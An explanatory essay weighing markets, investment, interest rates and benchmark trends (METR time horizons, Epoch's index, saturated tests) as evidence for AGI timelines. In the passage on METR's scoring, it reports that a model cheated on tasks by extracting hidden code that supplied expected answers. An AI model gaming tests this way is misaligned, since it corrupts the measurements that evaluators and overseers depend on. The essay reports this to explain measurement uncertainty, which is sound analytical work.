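# Whether AGI timelines should be updated on markets and investment or on benchmark results

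## What is being forecast, and what counts as evidence for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. A forecast of when it will arrive is called a timeline. A full timeline is a probability distribution over dates, which gives the chance of AGI by 2030, for example, or by 2045, and the chance that it comes much later or never. Forecasters often quote only the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A timeline shortens when probability moves towards earlier dates and lengthens when the reverse happens.

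Officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories plan around such forecasts and revise them as news comes in. Some of that news comes from the economy, and some from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) advised fellow economists to watch four groups of indicators: research breakthroughs, the benchmark results of new products, the deployment of AI across the economy, and financial markets. He thought markets were noisy and prone to booms and busts, but a useful complement to the other indicators because investors look ahead. This advice leaves open how much a forecaster should update on each indicator, especially when they conflict.

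### Three stages with three different dates

People who seem to disagree about timelines are often forecasting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when the capability reaches widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. (Language models drafted most of the review's text; the researchers directed and checked it.)

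Long delays can separate the stages. American manufacturers adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since software spreads quickly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Still, there are already gaps between the stages for AI. In testing, OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI restricted it to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Most firms therefore cannot use it. Goldman Sachs analysts also found that about two-thirds of executive teams at major US companies discussed AI on their latest earnings calls, but most offered no specific evidence of productivity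 gains, according to ANI's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence*.

In the survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the forecast depended heavily on the target. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap partly by deployment, which they think full automation requires on top of capability, but they also list the gap among the effects of question wording. Wording probably explains much of it, because machines that outperformed people at every task could do every occupation, and seven decades would be a long time for adoption, even compared with electrification. Both medians were earlier than in the previous year's survey, by 13 and 48 years respectively,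 so the direction of change seems more reliable than either date.

Economists who write about finance and AI mostly forecast transformative AI, which is AI that greatly changes economic growth or living standards, or threatens human survival. This is close to the last of RAND's stages, and the choice of target affects which evidence is relevant. A benchmark score comes from running a model on a set of tasks, so it is most directly evidence about whether a capability exists, though it doesn't prove it, because broad real-world ability is hard to verify in a laboratory. Revenue requires customers, so it is evidence of deployment. Share prices depend on expected profits, and interest rates depend partly on expected growth, so both are mainly evidence about deployment and the wider economy.

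Good test results can therefore coexist with poor market results, since a capability may arrive sooner than people expected but earn money only later, or earn it for someone else. The two are still connected, because investors already value income they expect in ten years. If they confidently expected a capability to become profitable, prices should rise well before anyone deploys it.

### The likelihood ratio

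An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(observation, if the hypothesis is false)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

A forecaster who gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by some chosen year has odds of 1 to 3. She then sees something that is twice as probable if AGI will arrive by that year as if it won't, so her odds become 2 to 3, or 40%. If the observation were instead half as probable, her odds would fall to 1 to 6, or about 14%. The size of the change also depends on the starting probability, since a forecaster who started at 5% would rise only to about 9.5% after the first observation.

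The rule also applies to a whole timeline. Suppose the forecaster gives 25% to AGI by the end of 2030, 35% to the fifteen years after that, and 40% to later or never. An observation has a 40% chance of appearing if AGI comes by the end of 2030 and a 20% chance in each of the other two cases. Multiplying each case's probability by the chance of the observation gives 0.10, 0.07 and 0.08, which add up to 0.25, and dividing each by that sum gives 40%, 28% and 32%. If the probability within the fifteen years is spread evenly, this evidence, which doubles her odds of AGI by the end of 2030, moves her median from 2041 to 2036. The figures are invented, but they give a sense of scale.

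In the formula, an observation changes the forecast only through its likelihood ratio, however surprising it is. Suppose that AI shares lose a tenth of their value in one month out of twenty, whether AGI is near or far off. Such a fall is rare, costs many people money and is widely reported. But its likelihood ratio is 5% divided by 5%, or 1, so a forecaster who gave a 25% probability that AGI is near should still give 25%.

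Forecasters can make a similar mistake with benchmark records. Sarma and colleagues recount that four laboratories released major new models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and that each model briefly took top positions on capability benchmarks before the next overtook it. A forecaster who would expect a run of records whether progress is slow or fast learns little from the fact that another was set. She may learn more from the size of the gain, if she already had a view of how large it would be.

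The likelihood ratio also depends on the hypothesis. A model passing a hard software engineering test might be twice as likely if AI will be able to do most valuable work by 2032 as it would be otherwise, but hardly more likely if AI will have transformed the economy by then. Anyone who says that an observation "shortens timelines" should therefore specify which event they are forecasting.

### Five kinds of economic evidence

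Commentary on AI and money tends to conflate asset prices, sentiment, capital expenditure, revenue and competitive behaviour, which different people decide for different reasons.

Asset prices are what buyers pay for shares, bonds and other claims on future income. The case for taking them seriously rests on the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the available information because traders profit by correcting them. If a chip maker's shares sold for less than its likely future income justified, traders who noticed would buy them, pushing the price up until the shares were no longer underpriced. On this view, a forecaster who expects AGI much sooner than share prices seem to imply should ask what she knows that thousands of traders with money at stake do not. But the correction depends on some traders believing that the current price is wrong, so if everyone deferred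 to prices, nobody would correct them.

Even a perfectly efficient share price is an estimate of income to the owner, adjusted for interest and risk, and the date of AGI affects it only indirectly. On 30 November 2026, shares in the AI company Anthropic rose 15.9%. According to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first long phase of training, by at least six weeks to improve security. Several other AI shares also rose that day, so the delay may have had little to do with the gain. But Anthropic's share price rose alongside news that, taken by itself, means its next model will arrive later.

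Prices also don't all move together, so anyone who cites "the market" on AI has to choose which market to use. A few days earlier, shares in the chip maker Nvidia had jumped on the return of its chief executive, while the extra yield that lenders demand on investment-grade corporate bonds barely changed, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos*.

Sentiment is investors' optimism or pessimism, which analysts read from surveys, investors' positions and price moves. It overlaps with prices but is not the same thing. *黃仁勳復職也沒用？*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cites analysts who attribute the severity of the November swings mainly to hedge funds that had bought AI shares with borrowed money and had to sell as prices dropped. A fund that sells because its lender wants cash back may be no more pessimistic about AI than before.

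Capital expenditure is money that a firm spends on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Most of this spending comes from the hyperscalers, the few firms that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Managers decide how much to spend, and they often know about unreleased models that outside shareholders don't. Sarma and colleagues treat this spending as an implicit forecast. It can keep rising while the firm's shares fall.

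Revenue is what customers pay, so it depends on people finding the systems useful enough to buy at the going price. AI companies often announce a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If sales are growing fast, the run rate can be far above the revenue the company has booked in any year.

Competitive behaviour covers how firms respond to one another, such as by matching a rival's spending, cutting prices, or hurrying or delaying a release. PYMNTS reported that Meta released a model for repetitive tasks at $0.10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) in the same week that a widely cited index had a new leader. Rivalry makes the other four harder to interpret, because it can raise capital expenditure even when no firm involved has come to think AGI is nearer, and can hold revenue down while the systems improve.

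### Investment as a sign and as a cause

Investment can inform a forecast in two ways. It is a sign of what informed people believe, since they would be unlikely to spend so much on a technology they expected to disappoint. It also causes progress by paying for the computing power that laboratories use to train and run their models. In *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argues that a loss of funding would limit the training of new models even if current methods were close to AGI, and that this alone would change timelines. The contributor separates this from the question of whether the end of a bubble would also show AGI to be less feasible. A reader's comment on Benjamin Todd's newsletter says that investment draws in computing power and people, which drive progress, and that a crash would interrupt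 both. A reply agrees, provided that investment in computing power falls significantly and stays down.

Korinek distinguishes between primary markets, where investors put money into AI firms that can spend it on chips, and secondary markets, where investors trade existing shares and the firm receives nothing. Secondary-market prices can therefore indicate what investors believe without the trades directly funding the firm, though a firm whose shares have dropped will usually find it harder to raise new money.

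An event can also affect when AGI arrives while revealing almost nothing about the technology. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months as data centre backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a fall in AI shares after voters in the American midterm elections backed limits on data centres. The voters had no special knowledge of what the next models could do, so the result is a poor guide to the technology. The limits could still delay AGI if they hold up construction. A likelihood ratio for "AGI by 2035" includes both what the event reveals and its effect on progress, because AGI by 2035 is less probable with less computing power. It still helps to estimate the two separately, because what an event reveals about the technology is available at once, whereas its effect on progress depends on whether spending falls, by how much and for how long.

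In the autumn of 2026, AI shares fell steeply within weeks of new models setting record scores on capability benchmarks. Should AGI timelines lengthen, shorten or stay the same?

Someone who wanted to shorten their timeline would start from benchmark scores, such as the 65 that put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead on Artificial Analysis's composite index (2026), and would have to show that the gain was larger than their timeline already assumed. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the case for lengthening. It argues that signs of a bubble are a problem for the idea of imminent AGI, on the grounds that businesses get little practical value from generative AI and that benchmarks are a poor measure of real-world ability. This argument applies to the market swings of autumn 2026 only if investors sold because they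 had come to doubt the technology. AP instead attributed the swings to an old fear that AI will not earn enough to repay the investment, high interest rates that make data centres more expensive to finance, and an election that may bring tighter restrictions. Only the fear about profit has much to do with what the models can do, and a firm's profits can also fall short because rivals undercut it. The interest rates and the election could still delay AGI by making computing power harder to pay for or to build.

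## What benchmark results show about the distance to AGI

Many forecasters revise their AGI timelines mainly on benchmark results because benchmarks test the AI system itself and results often come out within weeks of a model's release. Scores have also risen fairly steadily, so a forecaster can extrapolate them to the level she thinks AGI requires. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania writes that people who see AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while one of his critics cites exponential growth on several capability measures as grounds for very short timelines.

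Trends in benchmark results matter most for timelines, because a single score doesn't show how fast AI is improving. The evidence for these trends is strong for tasks that a computer can check, and much weaker for other kinds of work.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

An ordinary test score is hard to extrapolate, because it can't rise above 100% and gives little idea of how hard the questions were. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, addressed this by measuring tasks by how long they take people. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people with relevant expertise typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

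METR starts from a suite of tasks, about 230 by early 2026, which range from one second of human work to more than twenty hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the answer. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no such times, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs the model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for the curve that is equivalent to

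P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the time horizon.

METR's data put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those values imply a β of about 0.6, and the curve then predicts success on 81% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 40% of attempts at 24-hour tasks. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, an employer can't count on the model to complete every task shorter than 12 hours. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes much faster.

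The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes intervals of this kind to a shortage of long tasks. The fitted curve can also give a lower horizon for strictly better performance. When METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now drop more steeply.

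METR's paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger suite, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for that suite as well, and METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

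*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

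The forecast depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. METR's original trend reached tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If task length started at 40 hours when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in spring 2027.

### Combining many tests in one index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a number for capability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch chooses the numbers that best fit all the published scores at once. The method resembles METR's, but it estimates difficulty from AI models' performance instead of human working times.

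The method can compare models that never took the same test. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra would be hard to compare directly, because a test that challenges one is much too hard or too easy for the other. The method links them through models released between them, which took tests in common with both. The resulting scale has arbitrary units, and no point on it marks AGI.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model a score of 167. Epoch estimates that frontier scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

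In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double in a little over four months, which is close to METR's recent figures. This match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the rule comes from METR's own sample of models and both measures depend heavily on problems with checkable answers.

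### What else a score depends on

A benchmark tests the AI system directly, but the score also depends on the software around the model, the quality of the questions and what the scorer counts as a success.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% and 99.9%, both far above the March score. The two scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. The lower score used a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike, and the higher one used context-management features designed by OpenAI. A forecaster comparing Astra with earlier models should use 62.7%, but 99.9% may be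 a better guide to what a company could build with it.

Faulty questions also distort scores, though less visibly. SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 repairs to real software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about a sixth of the benchmark.

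OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This exposure, called contamination, raises scores because a model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. When scores are already near the top of such a benchmark, a further gain may reflect better programming or better recall of the answers a faulty test accepts.

To check for contamination, METR recalculated its time horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. METR thinks the high scores were genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

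METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how cheating is scored. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's normal method. It was 71 hours when those attempts were discarded and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, an increase that would take about 16 months at the recent rate of growth.

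METR considered none of the three robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be right, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result can't also count as an independent test of the trend.

Companies' own benchmark comparisons need similar care. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it reported a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks, while Anthropic's covered only 113.

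### Witkin's objections to the METR trend

A test has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. Forecasters use performance on METR's tidy programming tasks to measure progress towards AI that can do most valuable work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the results reveal almost nothing about that progress.

He objects to the tasks because, as METR acknowledges, they lack much of what makes real work hard. They rarely penalize a single mistake, they involve no other agents, and their environment doesn't change. When METR split its original tasks by "messiness", no model then tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He also suspects contamination, because 21 of the 35 groups of tasks he could identify in METR's main source had public tasks or public solutions.

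He is most critical of the human completion times. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people its staff knew. These people often lacked the relevant background, and METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most could not expect to win. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired professionals. If the human times are too long, METR has overestimated the models' time horizons.

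METR did not comment for Witkin's article, but one of the original paper's main authors covers much of the same ground in a post on the method's limits. In it, METR (2026) concedes that the horizons are imprecise but stands by the long-run trend. The longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so errors in individual times have little effect on the slope. If every human time were ten times too long, today's time horizon of a working week would really be four hours. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the trend would then reach any given level only a year later than it now appears to.

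Witkin's best argument is his reply that the errors are probably not uniform, since expertise is likely to save more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose METR's task times are accurate for one-minute tasks but ten times too long for week-long tasks. Going from one minute to what METR counts as a week would then take about 8 doublings instead of 11, and the average doubling time would be about 40% longer than METR thinks. The trend would be considerably slower but still exponential. But if most of the error is in the longest tasks, it would affect the recent acceleration more. METR raises this possibility in its own post, because most of the longer tasks in the older suite had estimated times and no human attempts.

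His critique therefore weakens the estimates of the current horizon and of the faster doubling since 2024 more than it weakens the evidence that a trend exists. Contamination also looks less serious than he suggests, because most horizons changed little when METR removed the public tasks. One reader rightly points out in a reply to his article that the graph clearly contains some information, so it justifies some update.

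### From test tasks to real work

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a follow-up by METR, examines how far METR's trend extends beyond programming, using other benchmarks that include ones for self-driving and for operating a computer through its screen. Horizons grew exponentially in other domains too, but their lengths varied greatly. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. AGI by the definition used here needs most of these abilities, so the slower ones may determine when it arrives.

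Work that depends on judgement is harder for AI models, because training works best where a computer can check the answer. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

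The best evidence on real work comes from inside the laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

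Naam uses these data and others from Google to argue that forecasters have been badly misled. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for badly posed tasks, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from the Epoch index are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. He also says that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success has grown far more slowly than METR's trend, so the gap is widening.

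His conclusion depends partly on the choice of 80%. Fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's four success rates gives an 80% horizon that rises only from about 13 minutes in March to about 16 in October. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The fit is rough because it uses only two task lengths for each date, and OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed what they give to agents as the models improved. Still, the agents seem to be improving quite quickly at completing long tasks some of the time, but slowly at completing short ones reliably.

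Even the more favourable measure gives a later forecast. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks kept doubling every five months, it would reach one working month around mid-2029, two years later than on METR's suite. Part of the difference probably comes from the people used for comparison, since OpenAI's researchers know their own systems and METR's hired professionals started each task without prior context.

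### How forecasters have updated

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its timelines in response to a benchmark. The group forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" stage, at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier.

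The group called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence on coding automation, though it also cited the spread and revenue of coding agents and the views of researchers at AI companies. Its medians also depended on a parameter that existing results do little to settle, which sets how much easier or harder each further doubling becomes. METR points out in a post on the limits of its method that this parameter can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

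A larger shift followed in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR attributed around 80% of it to the use of AI in research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's response that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". By "intelligence explosion" he meant a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own development.

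The data behind the speed-up have some of the weaknesses already described. METR warned that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to verify, may overstate the real improvement. It also warned that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

Unlike some forecasters, the blogger thezvi made only minor changes to his forecast in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, because he already thought progress was accelerating. He adds that results from public models alone can be read as a single jump without lasting acceleration, and that the case for acceleration relies on models Anthropic has not released.

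Experts as a group appear to have underestimated how fast benchmark results would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concluded that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A smaller example is the length of problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts this horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

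An expert who predicted a late date for AGI because they expected slow progress on such tests should therefore move it earlier. An expert who expected rapid gains on tests, but thought that poor reliability or judgement would delay AGI, has much less reason to do so.

### What a saturated test can still reveal

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. When FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). Epoch's correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores aren't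 strictly comparable, but corrections could hardly account for most of such a large rise.

The result is strong evidence against the view that current methods cannot solve such problems. It bears on the date of AGI mostly because of how quickly it came. Someone who expected the tier to last until 2030 has learned that mathematical ability grew faster than she thought, and should shorten her timeline if it depended on slower growth.

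The mere fact that a test became saturated is much weaker evidence. Test makers mostly choose tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, as METR acknowledges in its post. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Tests chosen this way would saturate whether AGI was five years away or thirty, and any further near-perfect score on a saturated test has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

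Benchmarks are more informative when AI systems still have room to improve on them. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners decide in advance what should trigger a reassessment, such as an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If METR's trend continues, AI systems will be able to complete test tasks of that length early in 2027. But on OpenAI's real research tasks, agents still fail more than half the time at work that takes a person two to four hours.

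## What long-term interest rates say about expected AGI

A forecaster who is unsure how far to trust benchmark trends can look at the prices of long-term government bonds for one sign of whether investors believe them. The price of a bond that pays out in thirty years depends on how much investors think they will want the money by then, and AGI could change that a great deal. The price doesn't depend on which laboratory succeeds or how much profit it makes.

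Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that expecting advanced AI would raise real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. People who expect AI to make them much richer by 2045 have less reason to save today, and some will want to borrow against their future wealth. If they instead expect AI to have killed everyone by 2045, they have no reason to save for that date. In both cases less money is available to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

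Long-term real rates were low when the post appeared. The US 30-year rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues reasoned that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit. Because they find the efficient market hypothesis a reasonable starting point, they concluded that forecasters should probably move away from very short timelines.

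The argument doesn't depend on whether investors expect AI to go well or badly, since either expectation raises long-term interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless and higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits.

However, the argument is about a more extreme event than AGI. In the post's model, transformative AI either causes extinction or raises growth to 30% a year, enough to double the economy in under three years. AI that could do most valuable work might raise growth much less, at least at first.

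### How much a chance of AGI should raise the rate

The argument rests on a standard formula from economics:

r = ρ + γg + x

Here r is the yearly real interest rate and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption. Impatience, ρ, is how much less people value something because it comes a year later. The curvature of utility, γ, sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The last term, x, is the yearly risk of extinction, which the post includes in ρ. Under log utility, a common assumption, γ is 1, so someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

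Uncertainty about growth, by contrast, lowers interest rates, because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic paper that grew out of the post, therefore subtracts ½γ² times the variance of growth from the rate. News about AI that raised both expected growth and uncertainty could leave the rate unchanged.

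A simple example, not taken from the post or the paper, illustrates the size of the effect. With impatience of 1%, log utility, 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3% at every maturity. If growth is instead certain to jump to 30% after year 20, average growth over thirty years is 11.3%, and the 30-year real rate is about 12.3%.

If the jump is uncertain, the interest rate should be calculated from the bond's average price, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A promise of $1 in thirty years is worth 41 cents today if growth stays at 2%, and about 2.5 cents if it is certain to jump. At a 50% chance of the jump, it is worth about 22 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 5.1%, compared with about 7.7% from averaging the two rates of 3% and 12.3%. At a 20% chance, it is worth 33 cents, and the rate is 3.7%.

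The same calculation for a ten-year bond, with a jump after year 5, gives larger effects:

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | 30-year rate, jump after year 20 | 10-year rate, jump after year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 12.3% | 17.0% |

Most of a bond's value comes from the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive, because people would still badly want the money in those futures. A 20% chance of AGI therefore can't lower the bond's price by more than a fifth, however fast growth becomes. A fall of a fifth adds at most about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly rate on a thirty-year bond, and up to 2.2 points on a ten-year bond. The same limits apply to the risk of extinction. Investors could expect a substantial chance of AGI in the 2040s without long-term rates clearly showing it, but if they expected a large chance in the next few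 years, the effect on rates should be easy to see.

The post's own model gives similar results. It uses a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, smoothed to a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, and assumes a 15% chance that AI causes extinction if it arrives. This gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never arrives. Changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, since a dollar received after AI arrives is almost worthless to investors whether or not it causes extinction.

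Other timelines have very different effects:

| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

As a rule of thumb, the increase in long-term interest rates is close to the average yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. Cotra's probabilities average about 3.3% a year and raise the rate by about 3.1 percentage points.

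Chow and colleagues point out that real rates in their data never exceeded 5%, so the two shortest timelines in the table were clearly not reflected in bond prices. The evidence that the longer timelines were not priced in is much weaker. Without AI, the model predicts a 30-year rate of 2.8%, but the actual rate was 1.6%. Because of this 1.2-point error, the level of the rate can't show whether investors have added 0.5 points, or even 1.1, for AI. Chow and colleagues mention the error and argue that the difference the model predicts between timelines is more informative than the level.

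### The evidence from past growth

If expected growth had little effect on real rates in the past, forecasters could learn little about AGI from a low rate. The post compares real rates on inflation-linked bonds with growth over the following 10 to 20 years, using data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher growth generally followed higher rates. The post warns that the observations overlap and that both series change slowly, so the data contain far fewer independent cases than there are points on the graphs.

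The paper adds a better test, comparing real rates with professional forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, each extra point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample from 89 countries, the authors had to estimate real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, and the effect was only 0.19 points. They put more trust in comparisons of changes over time, which gave an average effect of about 0.5 points.

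If real interest rates rise by half a percentage point for each point of expected growth, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% that investors were certain of would still raise rates by about 14 points while it lasted. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the sample, whose forecasts came from ordinary economies. Growth expectations also explained little of the variation in rates, about a quarter at best for levels and no more than 10% for changes. A test of causation using news about patents was planned, but the November 2023 version of the paper has no results from it.

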